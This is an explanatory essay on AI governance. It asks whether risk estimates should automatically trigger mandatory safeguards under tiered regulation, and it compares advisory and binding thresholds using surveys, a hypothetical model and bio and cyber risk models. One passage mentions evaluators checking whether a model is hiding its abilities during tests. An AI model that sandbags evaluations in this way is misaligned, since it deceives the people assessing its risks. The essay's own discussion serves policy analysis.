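# Whether risk estimates should trigger mandatory mitigations in tiered AI regulation

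## What it means for a risk estimate to trigger a requirement

Tiered AI regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, puts heavier duties on some AI models, or on some of the companies that develop them, than on others. *Risk levels*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sums up the Act's principle as stricter rules for riskier applications. Under the Act, spam filters and computer games face few rules or none, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

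Tiered regulation needs a way to decide who has which duties, and an obvious basis is an estimate of the risk itself. If a new model's estimated risk exceeds what the law accepts, the law could automatically require the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. Or it could treat the estimate as evidence for a company, a regulator or a court to weigh along with everything else. Experts disagree about which is wiser, and the argument is hard to follow because words like "threshold" and "trigger" are used to mean several different things.

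### Risk, and three kinds of threshold

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Other fields use the word more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the general management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, with the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as the probability and severity of harm. AI safety rules generally use the second definition.

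A risk estimate can combine probability and severity without multiplying them. A 1 in 5 chance each year of one death and a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a thousand deaths both average 0.2 deaths a year, but a regulator may well want to treat the second more strictly. So a risk estimate should state both the probability and the severity, in numbers, ranges or words.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. AI policy uses three main quantities.

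A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

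A risk threshold limits the estimated risk directly. Few numerical risk thresholds exist for AI, so the usual example comes from aviation. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wants the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight hour.

Measures that are more closely tied to actual harm are harder to obtain. A developer can calculate training compute from its own budget before training begins, but compute is of little use in predicting the harm a finished model will cause. Capability tests are more closely tied to harm, but they require a finished or nearly finished model and can miss who will use it and under what conditions. A risk estimate is meant to account for the model's capabilities, its users and the conditions of use, but AI lacks the accident records and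 well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators rely on. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise.

Risk estimates may be easier for outsiders to check than compute figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outsiders may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers. In practice, all three jurisdictions compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rely on figures that developers report themselves.

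### Screening first, assessing second

Assessing every model closely would be expensive, and most assessments would find nothing of concern. Many proposals therefore use two stages. The first is a screen to pick out the models or firms worth examining. It has to be cheap and early, and can use compute, a firm's size, a model's test scores or its number of users. A closer assessment then determines which requirements apply to each model or firm selected.

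*Beyond Training* (2026) takes the typical view that compute remains useful for picking out models at the training stage but cannot be used to govern what happens to them afterwards. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, likewise recommends using compute to screen models and capabilities to decide on safeguards, with risk estimates as an input to judgement.

The second stage may involve two measurements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. A model can fail the first and pass the second, so a rule has to specify which measurement its threshold applies to.

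Passing the first screen usually triggers some duties automatically, such as notifying a regulator or running more tests. These duties are light compared with delaying a release, so most of the disagreement about automatic triggers concerns the second stage, where the consequences are more burdensome.

### What can follow when a model crosses a line

The requirement a risk estimate triggers can be as small as adding a paragraph to a board paper or as large as cancelling a model. The table lists these requirements roughly from weakest to strongest.

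| Consequence | What the developer must do | What it can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider | Take the finding into account | Everything else |
| Report | Tell its board, a regulator or the public | Whether to change anything |
| Test further | Run closer evaluations | What to do about the results |
| Justify | Give reasons for going ahead | Whether to go ahead, if the reasons hold up |
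| Obtain permission | Wait for an authority to approve | Whether to apply, and with what safeguards |
| Adopt a safeguard of its choice | Bring the risk down | How to do it |
| Adopt a named safeguard | Do the specific thing, such as securing the model's weights to a set standard | Details of execution |
| Stop | Halt training or withhold release | Nothing, until the finding changes |

The order is not strict. A regulator that rarely grants permission is tougher than a rule demanding one cheap safeguard.

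Definitions of "threshold" differ on what should follow when one is crossed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for scrutiny, which belongs in the upper half of the table. The OECD describes thresholds as points above which additional mitigations (measures that lower risk) are deemed necessary, which puts its definition in the lower half.

The best evidence on what experts want is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024, 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If a model exceeded a capability threshold, respondents supported extra mitigations (average 1.23), and a pause if the developer could not find adequate ones (0.83). If a model exceeded a risk threshold, they strongly supported further scrutiny before deployment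 (1.49). They also wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22), but the average rating was 0.00 for a strict rule against deploying any model over the risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lower support for a strict rule mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimation methods.

The surveyed experts were more willing to attach firm consequences to a capability finding than to a risk estimate, even though the risk estimate is closer to what people care about. Their answers are two years old, and they were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have biased them in favour of thresholds.

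### Three questions that people run together

One difference between triggers is whether the duty to act is automatic. An automatic trigger makes a measure compulsory once the threshold is crossed. An advisory threshold requires somebody to consider, report or explain the crossing, and then decide what to do. A rebuttable presumption falls between the two, because the legal consequence follows automatically unless the affected party proves that it should not. The AI Act's compute threshold works this way.

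A duty can be automatic whether or not the rule specifies what the developer must do. Many company frameworks contain "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer committing to enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That duty is automatic, and its content is partly fixed. Another rule could be just as automatic but require only that the developer bring the risk below a threshold, by whatever means work.

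Schuett and colleagues' respondents also supported a more flexible duty for risks between "broadly acceptable" and "unacceptable", under which developers must add mitigations unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). The duty to act is firm, but how much developers must do depends on weighing the costs. There is also a practical argument for leaving the choice of mitigations open. The same respondents agreed that nobody yet knows which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), so a law that specifies a mitigation too early may require the wrong one.

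Who makes the estimate is a separate question from who sets the threshold. Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They worried that companies might downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44), and they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies (0.79) for verifying whether a model had crossed one.

Experience gives this worry some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of widespread "null compliance" when firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, as they did under an earlier AI rule in New York. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies' current thresholds often cannot be compared or audited, so a company can defend a fast release while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'.

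How much a trigger constrains a company depends on who estimates the risk as well as on whether the requirement is automatic. If the developer makes the estimate, the developer can avoid an automatic requirement by arriving at a lower number. An advisory threshold with an independent estimate and published reasons could well constrain the company more.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a hypothetical model, Alder, took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. This exceeds the law's first screening threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Alder goes on to the second stage. A smaller model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not be examined, whatever its capabilities. Under the law's risk threshold, a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a thousand people or more.

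An independent assessor estimates that ten groups a year will seriously attempt such an attack with Alder's help, and that the help adds 2 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The assessor is fairly confident in the added chance of success but not in the number of groups, which could be as low as two or as high as fifty. That range puts the risk anywhere between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 1,000.

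Under an automatic trigger, an estimate of 1 in 5,000 is enough to make two safeguards mandatory. The developer must restrict detailed help with laboratory biology to customers it has vetted, and must protect the model's weights to a security standard stated in the law. As a result, Alder is released four months late. The developer can dispute how the estimate was calculated, but if the estimate stands, it must adopt both safeguards.

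Under an advisory threshold, the same estimate goes to an official, who must consider it and publish reasons for the decision. The official notices that the result depends on a guess about the number of groups, and that Alder did poorly in tests of the practical steps where novices tend to get stuck. Alder is released on time with a filter on biology questions, and a new estimate is due in six months.

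Which rule did better depends on how many groups there are, which nobody knew. If there are two, the automatic trigger added four months to address a risk that was already within the limit. If there are fifty, the official released a model with ten times the permitted risk, minus any reduction from the filter.

An official with discretion can also be stricter than the automatic rule. If the assessor had guessed four groups instead of ten, the estimate would have been 1 in 12,500, and the automatic rule would have required nothing, even though fifty groups remained possible. The official could still have required safeguards. Legislators could add a safety margin by setting the trigger well below the level of risk they consider unacceptable, but the rule would then catch more harmless models. If the estimate had been 1 in 20, the official would have had little room for leniency, and the two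 rules would probably have produced much the same result. Their results differ mostly when the estimate is near the threshold, where a modest error in one input can change whether the automatic rule requires safeguards.

### How thresholds reached the agenda

Governments and companies took up thresholds together at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Under these commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks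 below these thresholds.

This duty applies automatically, but the text leaves open what the company must do. The company makes the risk estimate. It also sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". Companies can define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so the text does not require a risk estimate to trigger anything.

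A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify common thresholds for severe risk and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. This has not produced an agreed set, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and universally accepted list. The companies did publish frameworks, and the EU and California have begun to require them by law. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in these frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Experts from AI companies, government bodies and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds again at the Paris summit, but according to the OECD's account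 of the meeting, what to do when a model crosses one is still an open question.

Existing and proposed regimes differ widely in how they link risk estimates to requirements. We can compare them on four points: what the first screen uses to select models or firms, what anyone estimates or measures after that, if anything, what happens when the result crosses a threshold, and who can depart from the rule and on what grounds.

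## A proposal to screen by compute, act on capabilities and consult risk estimates

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for keeping risk thresholds advisory. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they set out the Centre's recommendation to screen models by compute and base safeguards mainly on capabilities. Risk thresholds would help people decide where to set the capability thresholds. Companies could also consider them, among other factors, when deciding whether to start a large training run or release a model. For now, they write, risk thresholds should "inform" these decisions and not "determine" them.

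The proposal is mainly advice to companies, which make these decisions today. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the limits, because the public bears the harm and regulators have better incentives to take that harm into account. Their paper has been influential. According to Schuett and colleagues, it was named 11 times, more than any other work, when the OECD asked the public in 2024 for useful reading on AI thresholds.

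### Direct and indirect use

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. Before a major decision, a company estimates the risk and compares it with a limit that it or a regulator has already set. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again, and it goes ahead only once the estimate is within the limit.

Crossing a direct threshold can also have milder consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could then be required to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to veto the release, or to run more in-depth evaluations, perhaps with outside evaluators. These duties could be fully automatic without the estimate determining whether the model is released. Their advice is therefore compatible with automatic triggers, as long as the triggers lead only to scrutiny.

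Some industries set two limits on risk. Between them, companies must add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, an approach the surveyed experts also favoured for AI. This principle, called "as low as reasonably practicable", began in a 1974 British safety law. Critics say it is vague and can stifle innovation, but it allows cost to affect how much a company must do without permitting intolerable risks.

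Indirect use of risk estimates starts with setting an acceptable level of risk. The next step is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. The risk model shows the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. The company can then test models for the ability without making a new risk estimate for each one.

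In the example of Alder, the hypothetical model from the first section, the legal limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and the assessor expected ten groups a year to attempt one. Dividing the limit by ten means that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. Alder adds 2 in 100,000, so it is over this threshold. Evaluators must then work out what test results a model at the threshold would produce, for instance how far novices would get with a laboratory procedure when they can consult it.

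The guess about the number of groups matters as much as before. With two groups a year, a model could add a risk of 1 in 20,000 per group before it breached the limit, but with fifty it could add only 1 in 500,000. The right capability threshold could therefore be anywhere in a 25-fold range, and even precise tests will not help if the threshold is in the wrong place.

Indirect use lets people make the guess well before any particular release, when no finished product is waiting, and outsiders can criticise one threshold instead of a new estimate for each model. The disadvantage is that the threshold becomes outdated if more groups start trying. This is one reason why Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds both directly and indirectly, so that a direct estimate can show that a capability threshold is in the wrong place.

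Working backwards from risk can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. Thresholds based on possibility alone can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences.

The proposal is less clear about how binding these steps should be. It lets a company keep a capability threshold that a risk estimate suggests is too permissive, if the capability brings substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that the capability thresholds themselves may only inform decisions. A company could therefore probably adopt all of their recommendations without being subject to a rule that requires it to add a safeguard.

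### The arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons to have risk thresholds. The most basic is that risk thresholds concern what society worries about, the likelihood and severity of harm to other people. Compute and capability thresholds use proxies for risk, so they can burden a harmless model.

Risk estimates also allow comparisons between dangers. A company can estimate the expected deaths or economic damage from cyberattacks and biological attacks, and hold both to the same standard. If it sets capability thresholds without estimating risk, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one capability than from another. Koessler and colleagues concede that consistent estimates would provide this benefit even without a risk threshold.

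The other three reasons concern how companies and regulators behave. A threshold ties the risk estimate to a decision, which makes the estimate harder to ignore. Setting the limit before a model is finished makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. And a limit on risk leaves the choice of safeguards open while the technology is changing quickly.

All three benefits depend on the threshold constraining companies' decisions to some degree. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to weigh a crossed threshold against other considerations, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company that can do this can still rationalise a release. The behavioural arguments therefore favour a firmer rule than Koessler and colleagues recommend. They stop short of one mainly because of concerns about the quality of the risk estimates.

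They regard this as the key objection to risk thresholds. Without good accident records, estimates must rely on modelling and expert judgement, which work poorly for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues reply that better methods and records of near misses and small-scale harm would help, but they do not claim that these solve the problem today.

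Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology with so many uses that a developer can neither foresee nor be responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that in tort and criminal law, causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators can likewise specify which harms count towards the limit. Limits on AI developers seem most justified to them when a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer to hold accountable instead.

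Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They see the difficulty of these judgements as a reason to start the public discussion early.

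Other industries offer limited guidance on where to set the risk limit, because a regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit within a wide range. One review that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

The number also means little until somebody defines what it covers. Until 2016, US rules for rocket launches limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The rules then changed to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but about as strict overall. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios, since nobody can model every pathway to harm. That is sensible, but a developer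 that compares the total risk from a few scenarios with a limit meant for every scenario will look safer than it is.

The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase. It is unclear whether to measure that increase against a world without AI or against the models that competitors have already released. If every company compares its model with its competitors' models, each can claim to add little risk while the total keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that this could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most strongly to such comparisons for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

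### Fixing the limit shifts the temptation to the estimate

The remaining objection is that risk thresholds reward low estimates. Suppose a company has a finished model that poses a risk of 1 in 5,000. With no limit in place, it can argue that this risk is acceptable. If the limit is already 1 in 10,000, that argument will not work, so the company has a reason to look for a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that companies could use the uncertainty in the process to get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility".

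Alder would have passed if the assessor had guessed five groups a year instead of ten, and nobody could have shown that five was wrong. A request to double the legal limit would have been much easier to notice, and the company would have had to defend it. A fixed limit can therefore replace an open dispute about how much risk is acceptable with a less visible one about the inputs to a calculation.

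As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several people, which would keep any one of them from aiming for a particular total. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the model helps an attacker to form the idea, to acquire the material, and to produce, formulate and release the weapon.

This does less to correct a bias that the assessors share. If the total is the product of five probabilities and each assessor's figure is 13% too low, the result is half what it should be. That would bring Alder just under the limit, although none of the five errors would look suspicious. Whoever chooses the steps and combines the answers also keeps some influence over the result.

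Capability thresholds create a similar temptation, since a company that wants a low score can test its model half-heartedly. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened by Oxford researchers, notes that capability evaluations show only the minimum a model can do. Raman and colleagues say that, for a serious test, evaluators should have a version of the model that does not refuse their questions, be able to train it further on specialist material, and check whether it is hiding its abilities. An independent team with enough access can still discover a weak capability test by repeating it, which it cannot do with a guess about how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack next year.

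A more promising remedy is to have someone other than the developer provide the least certain inputs. Koessler and colleagues mention that regulators have intelligence on the number, capacities and incentives of malicious actors. Caputo and colleagues suggest that bodies such as government AI safety institutes supply this part of the assessment. In Alder's case, a government would provide the number of groups, and the developer would estimate only how much the model helps each one, which outsiders can at least partly test. The government's number could still be badly wrong, but it would not come from a company with a product to release.

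### Companies choose the safeguards, but regulators must check the estimates

Letting developers choose safeguards gives them an incentive to find cheaper or more effective methods, but the regulator still has to check whether the claimed reduction in risk is real. According to Koessler and colleagues, this takes a lot of effort and expertise, because each company's estimate needs its own analysis. They suggest that regulators require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Regulators may also have to produce their own estimates, since companies have a reason to submit low ones. Regulators could then have to understand every safeguard a company might choose, even though the rule was supposed to spare them from choosing safeguards themselves.

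Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to divide this work, both of which place AI systems in tiers by expected harm. Under a "risk budget", companies choose mitigations that bring a system down to an acceptable tier, and auditors or reporting rules provide a check. This requires an estimate of how effective each mitigation is. Caputo and colleagues give the made-up example of a new refusal technique that makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help and costs $500,000. Under the other approach, the regulator names the mitigations for each tier, whatever they cost.

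They think the second approach might be better while the science of mitigation is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Its main advantage is that an inspector can check whether a company has installed a named security measure without determining how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Its weakness is that the law may name the wrong safeguard.

A regulator can combine the two approaches. Caputo and colleagues suggest that some mitigations, such as protection against the theft of model weights, might be worth mandating regardless of cost. Others, such as refusals, could remain a matter of choice. This seems more practical than using either approach alone, because regulators would need to verify numerical claims only where the best safeguard is in doubt.

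### What the surveyed experts thought of these ideas

The survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI shows how far other experts share this view. It is not entirely independent evidence, because Schuett also co-wrote the proposal, and Markus Anderljung, another co-author, is among the 54 respondents who agreed to be named. The table lists the average ratings most relevant to the proposal, on the survey's scale from −2 to 2.

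| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should scrutinise it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable estimation methods makes it hard to set and evaluate risk thresholds | 1.23 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold, the company should add mitigations | 1.23 |
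| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Because estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

The last statement rejects strict rules, so its average rating of 0.00 means that respondents as a group neither endorsed nor opposed that rejection. This is weaker support for the proposal than it may seem, since Koessler and colleagues do reject strict rules for now, and for the same reason the statement gives. The statement also combines a reason with a conclusion, so someone who opposed strict rules for another reason, such as that strict rules don't account for the benefits of AI, might not have known how to answer.

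Respondents were more enthusiastic about direct use (1.22) than indirect use (0.56), although Koessler and colleagues consider indirect use more important. Respondents were also almost as worried about the limits of capability evaluations (1.21) as about the lack of reliable risk estimates (1.23). The proposal assumes that capability results are significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. This may well be true, but these answers do not show that experts see a large difference.

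On average, private-sector respondents were neutral about basing capability thresholds on an unacceptable level of risk (−0.08), while other respondents were mildly in favour (0.70). They were also less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33). Companies may have good practical reasons for these views, but they are also the ones such rules would constrain.

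The sample limits how far any of these numbers can be relied on. The organisers invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Most invitations (268) went to members of the OECD's own network of AI experts and the other 111 to selected AI researchers, so this was not a random sample of the field. About 61% of those who gave their location were in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The questions about what to do when a model crosses a threshold came near the end, and fewer than 120 people answered each of them.

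### Calls for binding limits

Raman and colleagues, of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, agree that AI risk estimates are unreliable but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can measure the risk well, regulators should set conservative limits with a margin of safety and require developers to show that their models stay within them. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, because some harms would be too severe to learn from. They also think self-regulation has proved inadequate, so regulators should write the limits into law.

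They offer two ways to take uncertainty into account. A developer could check whether the average estimate of how much a model helps an attacker is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the plausible range is below it. The second test is much stricter. For Alder, the upper end of the range was a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The model would fail that test even if the assessor's best guess had been four groups a year, which was low enough to pass the automatic rule in the first section.

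Using the upper end gives developers a reason to reduce uncertainty, and Raman and colleagues say that a range overlapping the threshold should lead to further studies with larger samples. Larger samples work well for measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but a developer cannot use them to find the number of groups. A strict rule could then hold back a model indefinitely because its developer has no way to determine that number.

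The limits Raman and colleagues recommend are closer to capability thresholds than the term "intolerable risk" suggests. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than existing sources for malicious purposes. They accept that giving novices knowledge about such weapons might be tolerable if the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Without reliable estimates of that chance, they prefer to set the threshold low. They also say that crossing a threshold may call for stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt.

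Caputo and colleagues would use tiers to bind companies. A company or regulator sets the responses to each level of risk in advance, and a system should not be deployed if mitigations cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. They add safety buffers to allow for error, which should be larger where measurement is poorer and where the potential harm is more severe. They prefer numerical estimates where the evidence allows, as it may for cyberattacks, where incident reports already exist and small harms will probably appear before large ones. They recommend scenarios for risks with unacceptably large error bars, and capability-based tiers where even scenarios are impossible. Schuett also co-wrote this memo, so someone can evidently support stricter tiers and still be cautious about risk estimates.

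The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes tiers that would require developers to get a safety plan approved before training and to provide a safety case before deployment. The proposal emphasises permission, so a regulator would not need to treat a single risk estimate as decisive, but a developer could not proceed on its own judgement.

These authors disagree with Koessler and colleagues partly over who makes the decision when the evidence is poor. An unreliable estimate is a reason to prefer judgement to a strict rule only if the person judging has better information or can at least recognise when the estimate is wrong. An independent official with access to intelligence might meet that condition, but a company under pressure to release a model may have the information without the incentive to use it well. The case for advisory thresholds is therefore stronger when a regulator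 makes the final decision than when the developer does, although the proposal is addressed mainly to developers.

This matters more as emerging legislation increasingly treats companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold them accountable, a trend that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in their assessment of twelve such frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. If a company's framework says only that risk estimates will inform a decision, a regulator can do little more than check that the company considered them.

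### When the estimates would be good enough

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to be advisory for now, but would let them play an increasingly direct role if risk estimates become more reliable. The more a decision depends on an estimate, the more reliable they think the estimate should be. In the meantime, they want companies and regulators to practise making estimates, investigate how far they can trust them, and collect data on near misses and small-scale harm.

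They do not specify how reliable an estimate would have to be, or who would decide. Without such a test, companies could keep saying that the science is not ready, and they control much of the evidence that would show otherwise. Raman and colleagues suggest a useful minimum: evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Agreement would make a binding rule more predictable, but it would not prove the estimates accurate, because the evaluators could all share a mistaken assumption.

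Research from 2026 suggests that the condition is still unmet. In January, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommended combining capability tests with analysis of the threat landscape and the likely impact, because no perfect method exists. In April, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that there was no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. It predicts that progress will depend on independent evaluation and institutions that can keep risk models up to date, as well as better quantitative methods.

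## How reliable AI risk estimates are, and what their errors do to a trigger

Whether a risk estimate should trigger mandatory mitigations depends partly on how wrong it is likely to be. Researchers have published numerical risk estimates for AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks, with enough detail to show how they derived the numbers. One group of forecasters also predicted the results of a laboratory trial, which provides a rare chance to compare forecasts with actual results.

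### Asking experts for a number

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to ask experts. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It also asked 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert answered 0.3%.

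Participants answered again for 13 hypothetical levels of AI capability. At one level, AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. The median expert's answer rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4%, a reduction of about 68%, if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An AI developer could deliver only part of that reduction, because it doesn't control DNA sellers.

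The medians hide a lot of disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey by the same institute, in which 77 people answered a similar question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more. If a law set its limit at 0.1% a year, at least half of these respondents would put the risk above it and at least a quarter would put the risk below it.

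The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. Most participants in the original study thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%, yet the median in the later survey, conducted after that, was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, a law that made safeguards compulsory because of the original forecast would have acted on a fivefold increase in risk that the later panel's median did not show.

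### Building an estimate from its parts

A forecaster who gives only a total leaves others little to check. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks down the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could synthesise a virus in a laboratory
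- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people would then die

Righetti puts the current risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the capability scenario, where AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan, the risk rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Both ranges extend very roughly tenfold either side of the central estimate. The assessor's range for Alder, the hypothetical model in the first section, extended only fivefold either side, so real assessors may be less certain than that example suggested.

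The two ranges overlap, but the model may still show that AI raises the risk, because most of the uncertainty affects both figures. If only a tenth as many people want to attack as Righetti assumes, both risks fall tenfold and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. The estimate of the relative increase is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the absolute level, but risk thresholds are usually set as absolute levels.

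As with Alder, the number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 per million biology PhDs would try to make a virus each year, and 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates. Those figures come from case studies, comparisons with other rare events and judgement.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% before the AI capabilities and 0.6% after. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen those numbers.

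*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected that the evidence lacked detailed models of how better access to information raises risk across the whole chain, from planning to release. At least one such model now exists, but several of its links are still educated guesses.

### Estimating the cost of a ransomware attack

Cyber risk should be easier to estimate than biological risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never happened.

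*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, built in a project led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the models split an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting files, and assume that the attacker must complete every step.

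One model covers criminal groups of about ten people that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the central estimates are:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

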